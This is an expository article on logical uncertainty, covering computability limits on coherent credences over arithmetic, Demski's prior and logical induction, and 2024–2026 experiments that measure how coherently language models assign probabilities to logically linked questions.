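An assignment of credences is computable if a single program can take any sentence and return its credence to any desired precision. If the Peano axioms are consistent, no computable assignment over the sentences of arithmetic is coherent with them.

The proof uses a program, Contrary, that makes the assignment wrong. This version assumes for simplicity that the credences are exact fractions. Contrary calculates the credence in the sentence "Contrary prints 1", which is possible because a standard technique lets a program refer to its own text. It then prints 0 if the credence is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

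The Peano axioms prove the result of any calculation that finishes, because a proof can follow the calculation step by step. So if Contrary prints 0, coherence requires a credence of 0 in "Contrary prints 1", but the assignment gives more than 0.5. If it prints 1, coherence requires a credence of 1, but the assignment gives at most 0.5. Every computable assignment is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 about some claim that a finite calculation can settle.

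Mercier and colleagues prove the result differently. If the credences were computable and coherent, a program could go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, keeping the joint credence of everything accepted so far positive. At least one of the two choices always works. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent extension of the axioms, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce one.

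The theorem also rules out programs that only approach each credence from below. The credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, so a rising lower bound on the negation gives a falling upper bound on the claim. A program with both bounds could calculate the credence.

The proofs need axioms strong enough to describe computations. Without axioms, a reasoner can be coherent with little computation by being certain that the world contains only one individual, which has no properties. A program can easily check whether any sentence is true in that world. But this reasoner is certain of many things that logic leaves open. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) considers a reasoner who spreads probability over descriptions like Hintikka's, which list the kinds of individual that exist. It shows that the logically omniscient version of this reasoner is not computable, even in pure first-order logic.

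### Putnam's two requirements

An inductive logic is a system for assigning probabilities to hypotheses. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted its language to be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and its probabilities to be accessible enough for a learning machine to use. He also found a limit on such machines, and in a 1963 paper he used an argument like the one about Contrary against Carnap's programme.

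No computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. For any computable method that predicts whether the next candidate will pass an exam, we can define an endless list of results in which the next candidate fails if the method gives a pass a probability above 0.5, and passes otherwise. A computer can generate this list, yet the method never gives the actual next result a probability above 0.5, however many earlier results it is given.

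Gaifman and Marc Snir took up Putnam's project in 1982. They gave every truth of arithmetic a credence of 1 and imposed the Gaifman condition on claims about the world. They knew that, by Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such credences. So they proposed to count credences as definable if a formula defines the credences for claims without quantifiers, such as "candidate 4 passes and candidate 7 fails", since the Gaifman condition determines the rest. Mercier and colleagues object that this standard leaves out the richer sentences that were the reason for including arithmetic in the language.

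Dropping the Gaifman condition makes credences easier to compute. The distributions that Mercier and colleagues build by going through the sentences in order are limit computable, which means a program can produce an endless series of guesses for each sentence that converges to its credence. But nobody can tell from the guesses so far how close the latest one is, or whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about unlimited samples, but they often know how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows. Mercier and colleagues conclude that credences available only in the limit are useless to finite reasoners. Updating on evidence doesn't help, because an updated credence is a ratio of two credences with the same problem.

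Computability also bears on the dispute about countable additivity. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, by Josiah Lopez-Wild, argues that limited agents can't have the merely finitely additive credences that de Finetti wanted to allow, because no such measure is computable on a broad class of spaces. This gives limited agents a reason to prefer countable additivity where some countably additive credences are computable. The argument favours neither side for credences over the sentences of arithmetic, because no coherent credences over those sentences are computable.

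### Requiring only the logic a reasoner knows

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem of omniscience in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rules for a reasoner who hasn't yet proved the relevant implication. If A implies B, such a reasoner may have a higher credence in A than in B until they prove the implication.

Gaifman proposed in 2004 requiring coherence only within a limited set of sentences. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes a similar set-up, in which a mathematician with finite memory keeps only some sentences in mind. Two equivalent sentences must have the same credence only if a proof of their equivalence uses no sentence outside that set. The mathematician can be certain of the Peano axioms and still give one of their theorems a credence of 0.7, if every proof of it needs an intermediate step that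 isn't in memory. Once the mathematician adds that step to the set, the 0.7 conflicts with certainty in the axioms.

A computer can meet such a standard, because a finite set of sentences has only finitely many constraints. But the standard allows for ignorance and does not specify what an ignorant reasoner should believe. Someone who is 99% sure that a digit of π too far out to calculate is a 9 breaks none of these rules, although a probability of 10% would be far more sensible.

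### Building theories at random

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) defines coherent credences that a program can approach in the limit. A random process builds a theory one sentence at a time. It is more likely to draw shorter sentences, and it discards any sentence that contradicts those already accepted. The credence in a sentence is the probability that the process eventually accepts it.

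A small version could draw from four sentences with equal probability: "everyone passed", "someone failed", "Ana passed" and "Ana failed". If "everyone passed" is drawn first, "Ana passed" must also be true. If "Ana failed" is drawn first, "someone failed" must also be true. If "Ana passed" is drawn first, "everyone passed" and "someone failed" are equally likely. If "someone failed" is drawn first, "Ana passed" and "Ana failed" are equally likely. The credence in "everyone passed" is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the credence in "Ana passed" is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. These credences satisfy the coherence requirement that a universal claim be no more probable than any of its instances.

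The full process is coherent for similar reasons. A theorem never contradicts the theory so far, so it is certain to enter eventually. If A is in the theory and implies B, the negation of B can never enter, so B must eventually enter.

A computer can't run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation builds random theories one after another and searches each for contradictions, for longer each time. To estimate the credence in A, it extends each theory until the theory contains A or its negation. The share of theories containing A converges to the right credence, because undetected contradictions become rarer as the searches get longer.

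These credences don't satisfy the Gaifman condition for arithmetic. The condition requires a credence of 0 in the claim that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms. But if the process starts from those axioms, it has a fixed positive chance of drawing that claim first.

They also handle statistical evidence badly, a problem Hahn credits the computer scientist Paul Christiano with identifying. Suppose a reasoner learns only that exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ candidates passed. Its credence that candidate 1 passed should be about 0.9, but Demski's process leaves it at about 0.5. The process decides each candidate's result by a fair coin toss until the permitted failures run out, after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ candidates, and then passes the rest. Candidates with short names tend to come up early, so they fail about half the time. The credences still average 0.9 over all the candidates,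 so they are coherent, but nothing in the evidence justifies treating a short name as a bad sign.

### Recognising a pattern before proving it

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a method can meet this requirement even if it gives a theorem any credence until it finds a proof, then switches to 1. If the theorem states the result of a long calculation, the method might not give it a sensible credence until it has done the calculation.

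Their stronger standard concerns sequences of sentences. A sequence is quickly computable if a program can produce its nth sentence in a time that grows only polynomially with n. Let Mₙ be the method's credences at stage n. The method is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- Its credence in a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence provably implies the next, the credence at stage n in the nth sentence approaches some limit.
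- If φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ come from quickly computable sequences, and for every n it is provable that exactly one of them is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

The method has to assign credences to new sentences at each stage. Suppose a program prints 0, prints 1 or does neither on each input n. For large n, the stage-n credences in these three possibilities must add up to nearly 1, even if running the program on input n would take longer than the time available. The credences therefore have to reflect that the possibilities exclude one another before the method has determined which is true.

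The standard implies that if a program can quickly list sentences that are all theorems, the credence at stage n in the nth sentence approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Similarly, if a program can quickly list pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the difference between the credences at stage n in the nth pair approaches 0. The standard also implies coherence in the limit, because a program can quickly generate a list that repeats one sentence forever.

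*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* had earlier proposed a similar standard, uniform coherence, and left open whether any method meets it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a variant of Demski's process is inductively coherent. The variant draws random programs instead of random sentences, and accepts a program's output if it is consistent with the theory so far. The guarantee is about the number of stages, and a single stage can take exponential time or worse. The variant may also be poor at learning about the physical world. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that it lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts data by weighting programs by length. The argument is a sketch with an acknowledged gap.

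### A market that no efficient trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues replace these conditions with a single criterion based on betting. Each sentence is a share worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The reasoner's credence on day n is the price at which anyone can buy or sell the share that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover releases theorems one at a time.

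A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices. A program must be able to generate the strategy for day n in polynomial time, and the strategy's orders must change continuously with the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the limit on computing time makes their criterion weaker than de Finetti's Dutch book test, which a reasoner fails if any sure profit exists, however hard it is to find.

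Each day, a trader's purchases and sales have a total value in every world that the theorems released so far haven't ruled out. The trader exploits the market if its losses in those worlds never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

The criterion forces every credence to converge. Suppose the price of some share kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. A trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. This would earn at least 0.2 per round without ever putting more than one share at risk, so the gains would have no limit. (A real trader would phase its orders in gradually to keep them continuous.)

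The limits must also be coherent. Suppose the prices of a sentence and its negation settled at 0.4 and 0.5. A trader could buy both every day for 0.9, knowing the pair was worth 1, and gain 0.1 each day. Similar strategies enforce the other rules. If a rule depends on a theorem, the trader waits until the prover has released that theorem.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that a computable logical inductor exists. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and then finds prices that stop the large trader from exploiting the market.

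A logical inductor also gives sensible answers to questions it can't yet settle. If no efficient program can predict the distant digits of π, the inductor's credence on day n that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 0.1. If the credence stayed at 0.2, a trader could keep selling shares that pay 1 if the digit is a 7, and gain 0.1 per share on average. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that writers on the subject have wanted from a reasoner, and their algorithm has 12. They designed it to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed.

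### What the criterion does not guarantee

A logical inductor's credences on any given day can be badly incoherent, because the criterion rules out only unlimited gains and allows any trader a limited profit. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* describes the usual defence of such methods, which is that some Dutch book is always available but each one eventually disappears. The post questions whether this defence amounts to a Dutch book argument for reasoners with finite time.

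The criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any given day. Someone could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and the new series would still be a logical inductor. According to the paper, the algorithm is impractical and its convergence bounds are poor.

No method can have a general, computable guarantee of how quickly its incoherence shrinks. Suppose someone could calculate, for every sentence and every day, an upper bound on how far the credence was from being coherent with the Peano axioms, and this bound always shrank towards zero. The program Contrary could wait until the bound for "Contrary prints 1" fell below 0.5, look up that day's credence, and print 0 if it was above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. That day's credence would be wrong by at least 0.5, which contradicts the bound.

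Logical inductors don't satisfy the Gaifman condition either. If one did, its limiting credences would match arithmetical truth. This is impossible because a formula of arithmetic can define the limit of any computable process, but no such formula can define arithmetical truth. For example, by day n, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic is nearly certain that no proof of a contradiction has n symbols or fewer, but its credence that no such proof exists at any length converges to a number below 1.

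### The cost of believing every true "for all" claim

A weaker goal than the full Gaifman condition is for a reasoner's credence to approach 1 in every true universal claim whose instances can be checked by calculation. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, which logicians call Π₁. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. This more complex "for all, there exists" form is called Π₂, and "everyone trusts someone" has the same order of quantifiers.

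The mathematician Will Sawin and Demski showed that even this goal has a serious cost. Their result came from a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the main work on logical induction also took place. As MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises it, a computable method that reaches the goal and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ statements. Four assumptions are enough to produce a failure of this kind:

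- A program generates a series of credences for each sentence, and every series converges.
- The limit is 1 for every true Π₁ sentence.
- If the Peano axioms prove that one sentence implies another, the limit for the second is at least as high as the limit for the first.
- The limits for a sentence and its negation add up to at most 1.

The proof can use a sentence S that refers to itself: "For every positive whole number k, there is a stage after k at which the program's credence in S is below 1/k." This is a Π₂ sentence because the credence at any stage is computable.

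Suppose S is false. Then for some k, the credence in S is at least 1/k at every stage after k. This claim about that particular k is a true Π₁ sentence, so its limiting credence is 1. It implies that S is false, so the limit for "not S" is also 1 and the limit for S must be 0. But the credence in S never drops below 1/k after stage k, so its limit can't be 0. S must therefore be true. The credence in S then comes arbitrarily close to 0 at later and later stages, and because the credences converge, their limit is 0.

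The method ends up certain that a true sentence is false, and ordinary updating can't raise a credence from 0. The result doesn't imply that such a method would reject the twin prime conjecture, because S depends on the particular program. Demski's prior and logical induction avoid this failure because they don't reach a credence of 1 in every true Π₁ sentence. Hutter and colleagues' prior avoids it because no program can approximate it.

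### What carries over to language models

A language model with fixed weights, whose credences are read from its token probabilities, is a computable function from questions to credences. If it accepted questions of any length, the argument about Contrary would apply to it. Contrary would run the model on a question about Contrary's own output, then print the answer the model gave the lower probability. Giving the model more time to reason wouldn't help, as long as it eventually answered, because Contrary could wait for the answer.

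A real model accepts only a limited amount of text, so it can receive only finitely many questions. Some table of coherent answers to them exists. The theorem rules out any program that could produce such tables for every length of question, but not a model that happens to match the table for its own limit. In practice, even short questions can be too hard, because they can describe calculations far longer than any the model can do.

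None of this excuses incoherent answers about whether three students passed an exam, which a few lines of arithmetic can correct.

No one has shown that training turns a language model into a logical inductor. Ordinary training reduces errors in predicting text and then stops, whereas a logical inductor keeps revising its prices to prevent every efficient trader from exploiting them. There is no proof that a model's credences would resist exploitation, or even converge, if we treated longer and longer periods of reasoning, or successive versions of the model, as the days of the market. Even if a series of models did satisfy the logical induction criterion, its guarantees wouldn't cover the model in use today, because any finite number of models at the start of the series could give arbitrary answers without violating the criterion.

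## Experiments that put logically linked questions to models

Researchers can't determine from theory how coherent a particular model is, so they ask it logically linked questions and compare the answers. In 2024 the cognitive scientists Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that models' probability judgements were incoherent in ways that resemble people's. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested models for logical consistency the same year, and in 2025 Paleka and colleagues scored models' forecasts by the profit a bettor would make from them.

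Earlier models did poorly. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about 100 claims and their negations. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1, but in 59% of the pairs the sum was off by more than 0.1, even when five answers to each question were averaged. Three studies from September and October 2026 tested newer models and did more to separate real conflicts from random variation.

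### How noise imitates incoherence

Suppose a model's underlying credence is 0.7 that Ana passed and 0.3 that she didn't, which is coherent. Each answer varies around the underlying figure with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of the other. In one trial the answers might be 0.74 and 0.33, which add up to 1.07. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the total is about 0.071. For normally distributed errors, the average size of the miss, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

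average miss = √(2/π) × √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.056

A tester who measured an average miss of 0.056, the noise floor, would have no evidence of incoherence beyond random variation in the model's answers. The same problem affects every measure that ignores the direction of the error. For example, random errors can raise the guaranteed profit above zero but never push it below, so they don't cancel when the tester averages over many sets of questions.

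Averaging five answers to each question would lower the noise floor to about 0.025, and any larger miss that remained would point to a conflict between the model's typical answers. But repeating an identical question only reduces the randomness of individual answers. A model might reliably give 0.74 for one wording and 0.68 for another, so a tester who wants to exclude the effect of wording has to reword the questions as well.

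### Betting against forecasts of share prices

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two shares on each, for a total of 100 "stock-days". The prompt listed a share's previous 60 daily returns (percentage changes in price), divided by their standard deviation, but did not name the company. The model had to forecast the next day's return, z, in the same units.

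They divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges can be combined in 16 ways, and excluding "none" and "all" leaves 14 events, such as "z falls between 0 and 1" or "z does not fall below −1". They asked the model each question in a separate session and requested four decimal places, collecting 365,100 answers from 15 models. Since the 14 events include every other combination of the four ranges, the linear program tests everything coherence requires of a forecast at this level of detail.

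In one especially incoherent set, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so coherence requires the wide range's probability to equal their sum, 0.7833. A bettor could buy a third of a unit on each narrow range and sell a third of a unit on the wide one. The payouts always cancel, and the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011.

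Andrews and Sarkar did most of their detailed work with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. Its mean guaranteed profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six. Rounding alone could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, because it moves each answer by no more than that and the guaranteed profit is the smallest uniform change that makes a set coherent.

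The other models were worse, some of them far worse. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest mean profit, 0.1994, nearly a hundred times that of GPT-OSS-120B. On an average stock-day, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would have to change by about 0.2 to make them coherent.

The models differed much less in accuracy than in profit, with mean Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit but only 32 in Brier score. This is at least partly because tomorrow's share price is very hard to predict. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who quoted its fixed frequencies for every share would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. Accuracy would probably vary more in a subject where the evidence is informative.

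The rankings by coherence and accuracy were still closely matched, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues had also found that more coherent models tend to be more accurate. Some of the models' training data may extend past the dates in the sample, which could have improved their accuracy scores, and a model that had memorised every outcome would also be perfectly coherent.

### Linking two shares or several days

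In another experiment, the prompt showed the returns of two shares, A and B. Andrews and Sarkar asked the 14 questions about each share and 16 more about both, one for each combination of a range for A and a range for B. Without the joint questions, the answers about A are not logically linked to the answers about B, and the guaranteed profit is the larger of the two shares' profits. Adding the joint questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, which is more than the whole profit in the basic experiment. Questions that connected several days had a similar effect.

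Adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, so this increase could reflect only the larger number of questions. To check, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions, each containing the four ranges for share A and four joint events. In the "linked" sets, the joint events divided one of A's ranges according to what B did, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint event belonged to a different range of A. The linked sets gave an extra profit of 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days.

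This rules out the number of questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the model answers linked questions less reliably. The linked sets must satisfy an additional equation, and an equation is easier to violate than an inequality. A probability of 0.06 for "A falls below −1 and B rises above 1" is consistent with any probability of at least 0.06 for "A falls below −1", but four joint probabilities that divide up a range must add up to exactly the probability of that range. Equally unreliable answers would therefore produce more profit in the linked sets.

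### Small changes to the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the 14 events the same.

| Change | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often each range occurred in the 60 days | Lower |
| Tell the model to count these frequencies itself and then adjust them | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
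| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually higher, by up to ten times |

The first two rows look contradictory, since both changes direct the model towards the same frequencies. One plausible reason for the difference is that printed frequencies give every session the same coherent starting point, while a model that has to count them itself may count differently each session.

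The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a report that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The most damaging were a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a statement of optimism. An anchor such as 70% can create incoherence because the model applies it to a different event in each session. Suppose the model would have given an event 0.40 and its complement 0.60, but the anchor moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04. A user's gut feeling might be weak evidence about an event, but the model contradicts itself if it treats 70% as evidence for both the event and its complement.

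Averaging made little difference because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Random variation between repetitions therefore can't account for most of this model's incoherence. But the repetitions used identical prompts, so they didn't measure variation caused by wording, and the effect of the remarks shows that this model reacts strongly to wording. All these experiments used the model with the lowest profit, so they don't show how the other 14 would react.

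The method doesn't use outcomes, so it also works for forecasts that nobody can check yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. They found mean profits of 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the profit for the next day.

### Reasoning through a hidden fact

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models' credences satisfy the law of total probability when a relevant fact is hidden. Suppose an exam was either easy or hard and nobody has said which. The probability that Ana passed must equal the probability that the exam was easy times the probability that she passed if it was, plus the same product for a hard exam. In general, for a claim X and a hidden fact with possible states z:

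P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z), summed over every state z

where P(X | z) is the probability of X given z. One of Potash's questions is whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. A newspaper has reported that it won't, and the prompt gives the newspaper's record without saying whether it is a careful source. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the newspaper is careful, 0.114 that the plant closes if it is, and 0.374 that the plant closes if it isn't. The probability that the plant will close is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

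The model had to give each of these probabilities in a separate session. Potash compared its direct answer for X with the figure that its other answers implied. The difference, called the residual, is in log-odds:

residual = logit(direct answer) − logit(implied answer), where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]

A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%, and much less when it is near 0% or 100%.

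To separate instability from incoherence, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each check then has three residuals. Their average is r̄, and σ² is the variance between wordings, averaged over all the checks. The square root of σ² is the rewording noise. An average of three residuals still contains a third of the noise variance, so the formula subtracts it:

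persistent residual = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

If every check had residuals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the persistent residual would be √(0.09 − 0.01/3), or about 0.29. If the residuals were instead −0.3, 0 and 0.3, the value under the root would be negative and the persistent residual would count as 0. The model's answers would then be unstable but show no lasting conflict.

| Model | Mean size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
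|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

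GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct answers differed from the implied ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively, compared with 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash could detect persistent incoherence in GPT-6.1 Sol because the model's answers vary so little. The estimate of persistent incoherence for Claude Opus 5.5 is zero, but its interval extends to 0.14, so the data don't show which of the two models is less persistently incoherent.

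Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same mean residual, but most of GLM's comes from unstable answers, which averaging would reduce, while much of Gemini's remains when the wording changes. DeepSeek V4-Pro is almost exact on most questions and consistently wrong on a few.

The persistent residual depends on how much the wordings differ, and Potash's three wordings are close to synonyms. Some of the residual might disappear if the questions were reworded more thoroughly. The figures also come from only 83 checks on 57 questions, so the intervals are wide.

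### Where the hidden-fact test goes wrong

When the prompt stated every number in a simple problem, each model's mean residual was at most 0.055. The models did worse when the prompt replaced numbers with phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful", and worst when the claim joined several facts about the same person or organisation.

Potash built these multi-step claims from an existing fact-checking dataset and replaced the names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. One claim is that a publisher, Ostrander & Pell, has its headquarters in the Halvard Building, that it publishes Corwin Ashby's books, and that those books cover certain subjects. The shared names connect the three statements, and the whole claim is true only if all three are. The prompt then gives several reports about the statements from sources of uncertain reliability.

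With verbal descriptions instead of numbers, the mean residual on these claims was 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same models had residuals of 0.11 and 0.08 on fault-finding problems, which also used verbal descriptions but had only one hidden cause, so vague language is not the main difficulty. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's residual rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

The models erred in different directions. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their other answers implied, which resembles the human tendency to overrate conjunctions. Gemini tended to give it a lower one. The errors also vary from question to question within each model, so subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't remove them.

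Simpler checks found few inconsistencies. The models' probabilities for the possible hidden states typically added up to within about 0.02 of 1. Potash also asked what would happen to a battery if someone imposed a charging method on it, given records in which technicians had used slow charging more on one production line than the other. Nearly all the answers agreed with the models' other figures. In one case, however, DeepSeek gave 0.6735, exactly the success rate among batteries that happened to be charged slowly, even though its other answers were all correct and implied 0.605.

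Incoherent answers were also less accurate. Potash knew the correct probabilities and so could measure the errors. In every model, larger residuals tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as when the residual was 0.1 or less.

This relationship is partly arithmetic, because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Someone who doesn't know the truth can still use a large residual as a sign that at least one of the answers is badly wrong, but can't tell from it which one. In Gemini's incoherent cases the direct answer was usually worse, while in Haiku's and DeepSeek's the implied answer was. Over all the checks, the implied answer was closer to the truth in fewer than half the cases for every model.

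### Negations and the choice of readout

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, showed how much the readout can matter. They compared Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model with public weights. They ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off.

The test used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. Each had three possible labels, of which exactly one applied. For a pair of sentences, the labels were that the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For every label, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied and, in a separate request, whether it didn't. This gave 480 claims, each paired with its negation. They measured Qwen's credences both from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and from probabilities written in its answers.

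| System and readout | Average miss from a total of 1 | Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | Both answers "yes" | Both answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

Here a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes" and one below 0.5 as "no". Qwen's token probabilities gave "no" for both a claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. For the entailment label, they averaged 0.11 that the label applied and only 0.42 that it didn't. When Qwen stated its probabilities instead, they more often gave "yes" for both. Judging Qwen's coherence from one readout would therefore be misleading about the other.

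The yes/no formula's exclusion of hedged answers can't explain the result. "Yes" and "no" together typically had about 97% of the probability, and excluding the cases where they had less than 80% barely changed the average miss.

Li and colleagues measured Jev's noise floor by asking everything twice. If s₁ and s₂ are the two answers to the claim, and n₁ and n₂ the two answers to its negation, the contribution of each pair is:

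|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

The subtractions cancel any constant bias and leave only the noise. The difference between two independent noisy totals has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single total, and dividing by √2 corrects for this. The average was 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's miss of 0.064. The noise floor for Qwen's token probabilities was 0.006 on a smaller sample. Random variation between repeats therefore explains little of either result.

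Wording might explain more of the miss. Li and colleagues used only one wording for each negation, but they also asked whether the label was "either" of the other two, which is logically equivalent to the negation. Jev's answers to these two versions differed by an average of 0.060, nearly as much as the miss. Jev may have difficulty with differences in phrasing generally rather than with negation specifically.

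Checks on negation also gave an incomplete picture. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 in 159 of the 160 cases. The average credence for one label was 0.38, whereas coherent answers would average 1/3. This excess per label counts once when a claim is checked against its negation, but three times when all three labels are added up. The conflict is small here, but it shows how a check on a few claims can look tolerable while a check on more claims reveals a larger conflict.

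### One conversation or many

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared asking models linked questions in separate conversations with asking them in a single one. They built 30 scenarios from questions about future events, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives add up to 1, a more specific event is no more probable than a broader one, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found Dutch books in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the same questions in one dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for its smaller Gemma 4 31B.

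This agrees with the near-zero profit when GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events together. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found a smaller effect in newer models. One question describes Tomasz, a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. People often judge this conjunction more probable than its less likely part, that he drives a long-haul truck. Jhang subtracted the probability of that part from the probability of the conjunction. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the difference was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the models were asked for the probabilities separately than when they were asked for them together.

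That doesn't mean the models committed the fallacy. Sonnet, and Gemini at its higher reasoning setting, on average gave the conjunction a lower probability than its part even when the questions were separate. Jhang's comparison also uses average differences, which don't show how often individual answers broke the rule.

Asking questions together doesn't help every system. Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten of their questions about an item in one request, in shuffled order, and its average miss on negations stayed at 0.064. Jev's design isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it uses one question when answering another.

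When a model answers linked questions in a single dialogue, it can work out each answer from its earlier ones. If it has just given a claim a probability of 0.7, it can subtract to get 0.3 for the negation. Consistent answers in this setting therefore show that the model can apply the rule linking the claims. In separate sessions, it must produce matching answers without seeing the earlier ones, and this is the more relevant test when different users ask the questions.

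### Reasoning and updating on evidence

Potash found no sign that models were more coherent when they wrote out more intermediate reasoning before answering. The two most coherent models used the least reasoning, 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek, which came third, used about 16,900. Because these models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wordings that produced more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

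Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning helped greatly in a different task, updating credences on evidence. Bayes' theorem requires the new credence in each hypothesis to be proportional to the old credence times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In the study's artificial world, a protein belongs to one of eight invented classes. The prompt gives the starting probability and statistics of each class and the experimental results so far, and the model must give the updated probability of each class.

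Without reasoning, every model ended with a probability for the correct class at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian reasoner's. With reasoning, the newer models gave almost exact probabilities on problems that a formula can solve, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal reasoner.

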